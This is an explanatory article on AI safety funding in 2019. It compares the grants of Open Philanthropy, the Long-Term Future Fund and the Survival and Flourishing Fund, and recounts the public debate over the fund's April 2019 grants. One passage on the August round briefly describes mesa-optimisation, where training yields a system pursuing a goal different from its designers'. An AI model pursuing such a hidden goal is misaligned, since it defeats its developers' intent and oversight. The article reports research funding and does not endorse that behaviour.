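# Funding for AI safety in 2019: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

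## The funders of 2019, and Open Philanthropy's large grants to institutions

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, through accident or misuse. In 2019 the field included technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), studies of policy and forecasting, and programmes to bring in newcomers. Charities, university groups and independent researchers did much of this work. Many of them were concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

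AI safety work had few obvious funders. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy in 2019, attributes this to the incentives of frontier companies, which are rewarded immediately for more capable systems, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. The donors who did fund the work mostly belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Coefficient Giving compares causes by how much is at stake, how much more money would help and how little money they already attract, and a field with hardly any funders does well on the last criterion.

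Three funders matter most for 2019. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) took money from many donors, and a small volunteer committee recommended grants, mostly to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and drew on the judgements of several advisers.

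The table compares their giving. The LTFF's total comes from the fund's *April 2019* (2019) and *August 2019* (2019), and from the November list published by committee member Oliver Habryka. The SFF's total comes from its own grants list. Tallinn also gave in his own name on the same advisers' recommendations. The SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists those sums, with a warning that some of the grants might fall through.

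| Funder | Scope of the figure | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI only; a minimum | 6 | $61.9 million | $55 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | All causes | 49 | $1.76 million | $150,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | All causes | 20 | $1.80 million | $280,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, beside the SFF | All causes, last quarter only | 15 | $1.09 million | $150,000 |

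The lower three rows include work outside AI, such as biosecurity and research on ageing, so the gap in AI funding was wider than the totals show. But the totals also overstate the gap in one way, because Open Philanthropy's figure covers commitments of up to five years. Spread evenly over their terms, the six grants come to about $13.7 million a year, which is still nearly eight times what the LTFF distributed.

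### How Open Philanthropy gave

AI was a modest part of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the organisation, which had just over forty people, recommended 311 grants across all causes, totalling more than $200 million. He left the largest AI grant out of that review because he had already counted it in the previous year's. The other five AI grants in the table add up to $6.9 million.

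Open Philanthropy was not short of money. A year earlier, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky had explained that it would for now hold more in reserve instead of expanding its budgets. It expected eventually to put large sums into work aimed at the long-term future, but judged that work less ready to use them than its nearer-term causes. This helps to explain why its AI giving combined a few modest renewals with one very large grant. When staff found a project they believed in, they could fund it for years ahead.

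For most grants, a named member of Open Philanthropy's staff, the "grant investigator", looked into the grantee, and Open Philanthropy then published a page explaining its reasons. The investigator and the grantee usually both reviewed the page before publication, so it is a considered public statement but not an independent assessment. Open Philanthropy called its philosophy "hits-based", meaning it accepted that many grants might achieve little, provided a few succeeded on a very large scale.

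### The launch of CSET

In the clearest case, Open Philanthropy promised Georgetown University $55 million over five years in January 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Luke Muehlhauser (2019), who investigated the grant, announced it briefly at the end of February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the full reasoning. CSET was to be a nonpartisan think tank on security and new technologies, with AI as its first subject. It planned to track technical developments abroad, write reports and briefings with practical options for officials, and train people for key roles in the policy community.

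The case for the grant was that if AI kept advancing quickly, calls for government action would become more frequent. Such action, whether a large funding decision or a new regulation, could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. On this reasoning, it made sense to pay for good advice early without committing to a particular policy.

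Open Philanthropy also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that national security circles often treated technological superiority as if it were the same as security. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and are invisible in any one part of it. His example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important AI risks, including arms races, fell into these two categories, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. It had paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so their agreement was not entirely independent.

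Much depended on Jason Matheny, a former Assistant Director of National Intelligence who had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Its staff checked his reputation in off-the-record conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policy. They concluded that he combined these qualities "to a unique degree", and that the grant was the best chance they could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps they knew of.

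Open Philanthropy was fairly frank about its doubts. It considered the benefits and risks of advanced AI speculative and poorly understood, so a centre to advise on them might be premature. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and prompting regulation too early, though Open Philanthropy trusted it to be careful. Like any new organisation, CSET would meet unforeseen problems. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would "need to reconsider" its support.

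Matheny did leave CSET, but Open Philanthropy's support grew. He was still director when it added $8 million in January 2021. Later that year it added another $38.92 million over three years, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. When CSET announced the new money, its director was Dewey Murdick, its founding head of data science. CSET put the increase at $42 million, slightly above the figure on the grant page, and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The three grants alone total $101.9 million.

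By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Former staff worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress, and the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its research. This is CSET's own account, and it also lists citations by the National Security Commission on AI, where Matheny was a commissioner. Still, it is decent evidence that the centre quickly found readers and placed people in government, which were two of its three aims. The original argument also assumed that better-informed officials would take accidents and arms races more seriously, and we can't tell from reports or citations whether they did. Open Philanthropy had little evidence on that point at the time. In his review of 2019, Karnofsky saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and said the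 organisation was still developing its method for evaluating its own impact.

### MIRI and the smaller AI grants

Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge the quality of the work done by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation doing theoretical alignment research. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research agenda, and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. The next grant, made in February 2019, was for $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up from November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The money was for general support, including alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships.

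A new committee of staff and trusted outside advisers, rather than a single investigator, chose that sum. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the procedure. Members read material from a group of grantees and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and could vote to save part of it for later. Each grantee received the average of the amounts members proposed for it.

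Averaging can produce a different grant from majority voting, because one enthusiast or sceptic can shift the average. Suppose three members would give a charity $1 million, $2 million and $6 million. The average is $3 million, but a majority would support no more than $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement while making the result less idiosyncratic than one officer's opinion.

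Open Philanthropy also admitted that it was not giving these organisations the oversight and vetting it would ideally like to, given how much of their funding it provided. It added that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. A small donor who gave to MIRI in 2019 because Open Philanthropy had done so may therefore have been relying on less vetting than they thought. (The LTFF gave MIRI $50,000 that spring.) The committee lasted until February 2022, when two specialist teams took over its work.

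The remaining grants were smaller, and Daniel Dewey investigated most of them. Open Philanthropy gave $1 million over two years to Ought, a nonprofit working on "factored cognition", which roughly means splitting a hard question into small pieces that people or machines can answer separately. Two grants supported the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy had helped to launch in 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists one of $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. The other, $705,000 according to Open Philanthropy's grants list, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hired machine learning researchers to work with CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists a further $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's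 group at Berkeley, which is not in the table.

The AI fellowship was the exception to Open Philanthropy's pattern of funding institutions. In May 2019 it committed about $2,325,000 over five years to eight doctoral students, about $290,000 each, chosen from more than 175 applicants. It looked for academic excellence and an interest in AI's long-term effects, and let the students decide which research was most valuable. Their subjects, as described in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, varied in how closely they related to alignment. Smitha Milli at Berkeley worked on a problem close to the centre of the field, how a system could learn what people want when their behaviour is not fully rational. Aidan Gomez at Oxford was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, which is much less directly related. The fellowship was meant to support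 individuals and the community they might form, but its selection still favoured candidates whom leading universities had already chosen.

### The weight of one donor

Open Philanthropy accounts for more than 90% of the funding in the table above. A field so dependent on one source may come to reflect that source's opinions and inherit its mistakes. Ought, for example, depended on two sources for almost all its money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $50,000 in April 2019, partly because of this dependence and Ought's efforts to reduce it.

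The other funders were also only partly independent checks, because some people had held roles at more than one funder. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and in 2019 she also sat on the LTFF's committee. Two other members of that committee, Habryka and Alex Zhu, advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the last quarter of the year. Such overlap is common in a small field and need not be improper, but an applicant whom one funder turned down might encounter some of the same people at the next.

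The objection was raised publicly in October 2023, after Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), critics charged that a group with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was shaping AI policy out of public view, and feared that its concern with long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate problems. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship, had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon and CSET were separate grantees, but CSET's stated goals had included training people for policy roles from the start, so the criticism also applies to the 2019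 grant.

Defenders answer that government lacks people who understand the technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that policymakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Horizon existed to supply technically trained staff for one or two years at a time. This is a fair argument that the staff were needed, but it does not address the complaint that a single donor was paying for them. The Chronicle also noted that this donor had been an early backer of OpenAI.

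The CSET grant doesn't fit well with the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was secretly campaigning for regulation, because in 2019 it listed premature regulation among the harms it feared the grant might cause. A critic who thinks the funder is too close to the AI companies could read the same passage as confirmation. The evidence from 2019 gives little support to either of these opposing criticisms. The criticism about concentration is stronger, since Open Philanthropy had conceded much of it when it set up the committee for MIRI and similar grantees.

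A further defence is that nobody kept other donors out, which is true, although Karnofsky described outreach to them in 2019 as a "relatively low priority". The main step that year was an agreement with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, who would provide around $5 million a year at first for Open Philanthropy to allocate to long-term causes. Outreach has since become a higher priority. When the organisation became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it turned its programme areas into funds that several donors can support together. Across all its causes, it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Its staff still look for the grants in the pooled funds, but donors who want to make the decisions themselves can ask for a menu of options, which it offers particularly in areas where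 it thinks a wider range of funders matters most.

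## The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund offered donors a way to support newer projects than Open Philanthropy usually backed, but at first it supported few of them. It opened in February 2017 under a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy. By the middle of 2018 it held more than $1 million, and its website listed one grant, of about $14,000, to BERI.

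In July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the EA movement, publicly complained about this. According to the fund's web page, its manager had a record of backing newer organisations, but Beckstead had said he would mostly support organisations he already knew. Beckstead's reasons were that Open Philanthropy had far more money and could make most of the grants he wanted, and that he lacked the time to vet small projects run by strangers. He thought careless grants to such projects could do more harm than wasting money, because a weak project might represent an important idea badly or last long enough to keep a better one from starting. He also replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the fund's balance. The problem was less his judgement than the arrangement, which gave donors a smaller version of his work at Open Philanthropy.

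The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that hosted the fund, announced a new team that autumn. The chair was Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who had helped to develop and host the original websites of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The other members were Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. CEA hoped that a team would put more work into each grant, publish fuller explanations and find applicants through a wider set of personal contacts. According to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, Fallshaw stepped down in mid-2019 and Wage became chair.

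### How the April round worked

The team's first big grant round was in the spring of 2019. Applications had closed after about a month, but the team reopened them for another two weeks when a donor unexpectedly gave the fund about $715,000, according to its announcement on the EA Forum (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The fund received almost 100 applications.

Each member and adviser scored the applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly without consulting the others, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The team then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one person favoured. Between calls, members contacted references, interviewed some applicants and discussed their disagreements one to one. They revised their scores as they learned more. Almost every successful application ended with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined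 score above 3.

Some members were unhappy with adding up scores because it favoured proposals with broad but weak support, while the fund wanted to take chances on little-known people. About halfway through, the team tried a second method. Each member proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and, separately, how to spend 45% of it. A grant from the 15% share went ahead largely on that member's judgement, unless another member vetoed it. The team then added grants from the 45% proposals until the money ran out.

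The second method gives individual members a lot of power. With five members, the 15% shares could take up three quarters of the budget. In a round of about $923,000, each member could place roughly $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000, without persuading anyone else. Under Open Philanthropy's averaging method, one enthusiastic member could increase a grant but not decide it alone. The veto was the main protection against one member's bad judgement, and it only helps if another member knows enough about the applicant to object. In April the choice of method made little difference, since the second method, which the team adopted, added one grant and dropped another.

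The team could only recommend grants. CEA then checked that each one fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. Sources therefore give two totals for the round. The team recommended $923,150 for 23 applicants, while the Long-Term Future Fund's page lists payments of $875,150 to 21. Two contested grants that CEA never paid, of $20,000 and $28,000, account for the difference.

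Time was the main constraint. Habryka estimated that if he had only the application to go on, he needed another five to ten hours to assess an applicant properly, and he turned down some plans that seemed good because he didn't have the time. He had never dealt directly with about six of the people whose grants he wrote up, but in most of those cases someone on the team knew someone who knew them.

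Habryka roughly estimated that CEA's administration added about $2,000 to the cost of each grant, and he gave this as a reason for the fund's $10,000 minimum. One commenter pointed out that a $5,000 grant could easily do $50,000 worth of good, so it would make more sense to count the overhead against each application than to exclude small ones. The minimum also gave applicants a reason to ask for more than they needed. Both points seem right, though without the minimum the team would have had even more applications to read.

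### The case for small grants

The argument for funding individuals was that other funders were badly placed to do it. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, described a kind of pipeline in which the fund would support a project until it had achieved enough for Open Philanthropy and other large funders to evaluate it. He thought even organisations of two to six people were often too small to be worth a large funder's attention.

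A commenter on the April post tried to measure the benefit and counted 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, as grants that other donors would have missed. This is better read as an upper limit, because it includes everything except the three grants to established organisations and assumes that none of the other applicants could have found funding elsewhere. At least one of them, Jacob L., who received $27,000 for a platform to supply AI safety researchers with forecasts, had already received money from BERI and from a separate CEA grants programme.

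Three of the April grants illustrate the fund's reasoning. Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, received $30,000 to spend more time on alignment research and less on the teaching that paid for his degree. He was working on impact measures, which define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can discourage large changes. In his example, a machine told to make paperclips would then make a few thousand and stop. His own proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve other goals.

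Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he spoke to agreed. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong. He had started on real sub-problems before mastering the background, asked for criticism early, and soon produced new ideas and began collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka also consulted researchers he trusted who were excited about the work itself. Without their support, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, because he feared drawing attention away from better approaches.

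This is a reasonable way to fund a student, who may well change topic several times. Habryka did the same in August for David Manheim, who received $30,000 to study how companies and states might behave as AI advances. Habryka was not excited by the project itself, but he trusted Manheim to choose good projects. But outsiders can hardly check such a decision, because much of the evidence comes from private conversations with people the write-ups do not name.

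Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, aimed at technically minded young people who might join the field. Videos on his own YouTube channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the channel Computerphile often passed 100,000. Habryka knew of nobody else working on existential risk who had put serious effort into getting good at video. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a set of technical problems, kept it out of politics, and asked researchers at DeepMind and MIRI which ideas needed better explanations. The viewing figures are good evidence that Miles had an audience, but they don't show how many viewers went on to do research, which was the main point of the grant.

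Although MIRI received only $50,000, Habryka considered it one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future. Its researchers had surprised him with a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved. But MIRI already had solid funding, including far larger sums from Open Philanthropy, and he judged that an extra dollar would do more good elsewhere. An organisation can do excellent work and still gain little from another $50,000 if earlier donors have already paid for its best plans.

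He was not sure that this reasoning held for MIRI. He expected a few projects to do most of the good, and thought their success depended on things that change slowly, such as core staff and the choice of problem. If so, the best organisation might deserve much more money even after donors had covered its obvious needs. But he doubted that he could reliably identify the best organisations, and he saw value in trying many to learn more. He also worried that too much money could lead an organisation to hire too fast. He remained confused about what more money for MIRI would achieve, and planned to reconsider this before the next round.

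### The August and November rounds

The August round was about half the size. The Long-Term Future Fund's website gives a total of $415,697 for 13 grants, which matches the sum of the grants it lists. The fund's forum post (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) gives a total of $439,197 for the same 13 grants, but the amounts listed there add up to only $409,197. The lists differ because the grant to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a fiction writer, is $13,500 in the post and $20,000 on the website. No listed change explains the extra $30,000 in the forum total. It may be left over from a draft that included one more grant, since $30,000 was a common size. The website's total is safer to use.

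Habryka guessed, very roughly, that the August grants were 25% less cost-effective than April's. He could choose only from the people who applied, and often supported a project because it was the only one of its kind. The AI grants ranged from $10,000 for Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, to $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone. Skalse had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system which pursues a different goal from the one its designers set. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment of the past year. Whittlestone was to study how today's AI policy affects the long term, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

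Habryka said he might not have made Whittlestone's grant, the fund's largest of the round, if the decision had been his alone. He wrote the explanation because he had more time than the colleagues who favoured the grant. He spent much of it criticising her centre's work, so readers learned more about his opinions than about why the fund had made the grant.

Personal ties between fund members and grantees were common. Three of the four August grants that Zhu wrote up went to friends, people who had lived with him, or a company run by one of them. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to build technical skills, was living with Zhu at the time. Zhu disclosed each connection, and for Lynn he added a separate assessment by Habryka. Under the fund's informal rule, a member noted any such tie in the spreadsheet and the others decided whether that member should abstain. Disclosure lets donors discount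 a recommendation, but a second opinion from a colleague who also knows the applicant is a fairly weak check.

The fund's vetting could be thin, as its grants to the AI Safety Camp show. The camp brings newcomers together to try out research in teams. It received $25,000 in April, when Habryka said he would want to talk much more with the organisers before renewing. They applied again sooner than he expected and he ran out of time for that conversation, but the fund still gave them $41,000. He then discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different summer school. He published all of this himself and promised not to fund another camp without investigating it properly. In November the fund gave $29,000 to a camp in Toronto, after he had contacted more past participants and received mostly positive replies.

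The November round consisted of 15 grants totaling $468,000. Habryka gave the total as $471,000 because he corrected one grant from $23,000 to $20,000 without updating the sum. The explanations were much shorter than before, often a paragraph or two. The team had been busy with internal restructuring, fundraising and a debate about the fund's scope, and Habryka hoped to add more detail within a few weeks. Many of the explanations rely on testimonials. Vojtěch Kovařík, for example, received $43,000 to move from mathematics and game theory into AI safety, after a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said he had done well there as an intern.

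After the August round, a reader asked why so few of the independent AI safety researchers the fund supported had any presence online, and listed people whose public writing seemed more promising, including John Wentworth. A member of the fund's team replied that such people rarely applied. In November, the fund gave Wentworth $30,000 to work on a theory of abstraction, largely because established researchers had responded well to his posts on the AI Alignment Forum.

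Less than half of the year's money went to AI safety, counting technical research, AI strategy and governance, training and outreach.

| Round | Grants paid | Total | To AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 21 | $875,150 | $381,900 | 44% |
| August | 13 | $415,697 | $236,062 | 57% |
| November | 15 | $468,000 | $182,000 | 39% |
| Whole year | 49 | $1,758,847 | $799,962 | 45% |

The AI safety share depends on which grants are counted. Including three borderline cases raises it to 52%: Jacob L.'s forecasting platform, Manheim's study and a $52,000 conference on category theory, a branch of mathematics that some alignment researchers use. Adding the $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose reasoning workshops had drawn people into work on existential risk, would bring it to about 60%. Most of the rest went to forecasting, biosecurity, community projects and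 British government and politics. On the narrower count, the fund's AI safety grants for the whole year came to less than a third of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI alone.

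## The dispute over the April 2019 grants, and what became of them

In April 2019 the LTFF published long explanations of its grants, and the post drew more than 240 comments. Many were admiring, but others asked why donors' money should pay for fan fiction, or for people the managers already knew. Habryka wrote most of the explanations and answered most of the critics, so the replies reflect his reasoning more than the committee's.

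### How much evidence a grant needs

The most disputed grant was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. The applicant, Mikhail Yagudin, wanted the organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad to give the book to about 650 participants as a prize. The grant came to about $43 a set, which Yagudin called an upper bound. He expected the sets for the girls' contest, each with four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages, to cost $34 to $40, and sets from the larger print run to cost less.

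Habryka made his case in three steps in the Long-Term Future Fund's post. First, he thought the book taught people to reason scientifically, because readers follow characters who form a hypothesis, test it and drop it when it fails. A substantial number of leading people in his community had joined after reading it, including some of the round's grantees and committee members. Second, olympiad contestants are very able and young enough to change their plans. Third, the team had to be competent. He called this the weakest link, since he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was working with a summer programme for gifted students and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the book.

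A commenter named Morgan replied that this fell far short of the "evidence and careful analysis" that effective altruism promises. Morgan argued that books about effective altruism would be a cheaper and more relevant way to bring contestants into the movement, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Morgan added that the contestants were the people who least needed to be taught reasoning, and objected that the applicants seemed to have promised the books before they had the money.

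Yagudin answered that he had promised nothing and only asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor. Habryka said that recruitment was not the main aim, and that it would be wrong to press a movement on high-school students. The organisers were willing to hand out this particular book because they had read and liked it. Habryka had also taken part in events that tried to teach contestants about reasoning, and he thought they still had a lot to learn. Another commenter, Ben Pace, agreed. He valued the ability to think clearly in spite of surrounding incentives, thought even very bright people rarely learned it, and considered the grant one of the safest bets in the round.

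Several readers suggested a cheaper version of the same book with only the opening chapters, as CFAR had printed for its workshops, because 2,000 pages might put people off. Habryka estimated that a full set cost about $30 more than a booklet and would make a much better impression. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, of whom perhaps one would have read the book from a link, but this is very little evidence.

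The evidence for the first step was thin too. Knowing several people who joined after reading the book doesn't show what share of readers did. But the grant cost about as much as the fund often paid a single researcher, so it might have been worthwhile even if only one of the 650 recipients took up useful work as a result. Nobody in the discussion had data to show whether this was likely.

Habryka thought that grantmakers in general should fund what they judge best, even when they can't fully justify it to strangers, and should then explain what they can and look for counterarguments. This seems fair as long as donors know what they are funding. Morgan doubted that they did, because an introduction to effective altruism recommended the funds to newcomers without making clear that some grants were risky. Habryka replied that the fund's page listed its preference for early, unproven projects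 as a reason not to donate, and he offered to consider clearer wording. The concern about newcomers was Morgan's best point, and the fund could address it without giving up risky grants.

The fund had recommended $167,000 for three forecasting projects, including $70,000 for the prediction site Metaculus. Some other readers asked why it did not buy a stake in such companies instead of giving them grants. Habryka didn't know whether a charity could legally buy one. Ozzie Gooen, who received $70,000 to build forecasting software, added that a profitable version would probably serve a narrow market such as property and be of little use to the people he wanted to help.

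### Whether it helped to know the managers

One commenter wanted a fund where living near a manager, or otherwise knowing one, was not "a key part of getting a grant". Habryka replied that applicants could earn his trust in other ways, such as good public writing or a reference from someone whose judgement he respected. One applicant had a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Habryka hardly knew but whose work he rated highly. When another reader assumed that most of the managers lived around San Francisco, Habryka said only he did, and that CEA had deliberately picked people with different networks.

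He agreed that time was a problem. He estimated that vetting strangers properly would have taken another 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 that the round already required. At five to ten hours each, which was also his estimate, that would cover about 50 of the nearly 100 applications. A critic answered that two people working full time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for giving away nearly $1 million.

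The extra vetting looks fairly cheap. Another commenter calculated that Habryka's estimate of CEA's overheads valued staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, the vetting would have cost roughly $21,000 to $43,000, or 2% to 5% of the round. But Habryka thought finding people to do it was the harder problem, because very few had a record of good judgement in this area and no other full-time job. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had only 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million of grants a year. This comparison is less convincing, because checking a stranger who asks for $20,000 can take as long as checking an institution that asks for millions.

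Some grants went to people the managers knew well. Zhu recommended $30,000 for a former co-founder of his software company, who wanted to find ways of proving what a given AI system can and can't represent internally. Zhu disclosed the connection and said that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He gave almost the same reasons for two other grants. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the work, which was a better check than Zhu's own opinion, but they would do so only after the fund had paid. Habryka recommended $20,000 for someone who lived in his group house. He disclosed this and admitted that he had seen no concrete outside evidence of the applicant's competence.

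The largest grant, $150,000 to CFAR, also involved a personal tie. LessWrong, where Habryka worked, received operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee. He said he felt free to criticise the organisation, though working one floor away from its offices made him slightly more reluctant to be harsh about individuals.

He did criticise CFAR at length. He thought its introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past by spreading habits of careful argument and bringing people into work on existential risk. But all of the founding staff had left, the current staff seemed less interested in the workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. He recommended the grant mainly to give CFAR more time. It had skipped its autumn fundraiser because it first wanted to investigate its mistakes involving a panel it had set up to handle disputes in the community.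 He feared that CFAR might have to dismiss much of its staff without a grant.

Critics asked why the fund had attached no conditions, since an unrestricted grant would let CFAR carry on as before. One thought the fund should insist on a smaller staff. Habryka answered that outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can change, and that conditions encourage it to do the minimum and hide its problems. He preferred to say what would persuade him to give again, and planned to talk to most of CFAR's staff before the next round. The committee recommended another $150,000 in August, but the fund never paid it. Habryka's criticisms suggest that his connection to CFAR did not keep him quiet, but it could still have made him more willing to rescue the organisation. It would have been better for a colleague without the connection to argue for the grant.

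The fund also recommended $20,000 for a former CFAR instructor who wanted a year to think about rationality and test new projects. One commenter said that after two years in the field an applicant should have more concrete results to show, and that the planned work looked much like CFAR's own. The commenter also worried that organisations had a history of giving easy money to members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Habryka had not assessed the quality of the applicant's work himself and relied on people he trusted. He argued that charities in the field paid too little for staff to save much, and that people who left needed time to find the right next job. He did not expect to renew the grant without an exciting new project.

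A sympathetic reader suggested the EA Hotel in Blackpool as a cheaper way to provide that time. The hotel gave free board and lodging to people working on effective altruist projects, at a cost of about $7,500 per person per year. The same $20,000 would have supported someone there for more than two and a half years. This is a good argument about cost, but the hotel only helps people willing to move to Blackpool.

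### Whether looking odd is a reason against a grant

A commenter called anoneaagain listed some of the grants, including the hardback fan fiction and money for "unsuccessful youtube videos", and expressed amazement that anyone could admire them. Another reader found the comment rude but saw a useful warning in it: when a plan looks absurd to outsiders, its supporters should be especially sure of their reasons.

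Habryka disagreed. He thought that a project's weirdness was a poor guide to how much good it would do, but the best predictor of whether a major effective altruist funder would turn it down. He also noted that how a project sounds depends heavily on how it is described. In his view, the videos sounded foolish only because the critic had called them unsuccessful, when some of Robert Miles's videos for Computerphile had more than 100,000 views.

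The other reader also argued that a feeling that something is weird can protect people from cults and swindlers before they can say exactly what is wrong. The same reader said that many effective altruist organisations were trying to gain influence by looking respectable, so one strange grant could harm people who had no say in it. Another commenter said that a grant like the one for the books should be made privately or not at all.

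Habryka was right that oddness alone is little evidence against a project, and rejecting odd projects on sight would have defeated the purpose of a fund for newcomers. He had a weaker answer to the concern about harm to other people's reputations. He argued that the books would carry little risk because contestants would receive them without any mention of effective altruism. But the fund's public explanation made the connection, and anyone who searched for the grant could find it. Keeping the grant secret would have avoided that problem, but donors would then have been unable to judge the decision.

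### Whether criticism punished openness

Several readers worried about the tone of the comments. One called the post more informative than a typical GiveWell report, and thought that making Habryka defend every explanation against sometimes rude comments would discourage anyone from writing another. A second expected future grantmakers to publish less and applicants to refuse public discussion of their plans. A potential applicant disagreed, arguing that nobody improves without criticism and that people with this much influence should welcome it, even when it is unfair.

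Habryka invited readers to share their gut reactions, and later said he was quite happy with how the discussion had gone. Explaining his reasons to the EA Hotel, which had applied for a grant, also helped correct a wrong impression he might otherwise have kept. In private feedback, he had criticised the hotel for seeking publicity in newspapers. Its founder replied by email that The Economist had approached the hotel, that a journalist from The Times had arrived unannounced, and that the hotel had since turned down about 20 requests. When Habryka published the feedback in the comments, with the founder's permission, he noted that this criticism was mostly false.

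The explanations got shorter in later rounds. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Habryka said he had decided to spend less time on the fund. He mentioned the pandemic and his lower opinion of what the fund could add, so the shorter explanations are only weak evidence that hostile comments had worn him down.

The most practical suggestion was to spend about 5% of the fund's money on staff, who could answer routine questions, collect missing information from applicants, remove clearly unsuitable applications and help new managers take over. For the April round, 5% would have been about $46,000, slightly more than the upper estimate of what the extra vetting would cost. Habryka liked the idea of a part-time assistant but didn't know who would manage one.

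Readers also asked how the fund would find out whether its grants had worked. Habryka said the managers had no time for regular follow-up, but that he would look closely at past grants when people applied again. A new application would give him a reason to check carefully, but this approach would miss everyone who did not reapply, including people who had failed and given up.

### The two unpaid grants

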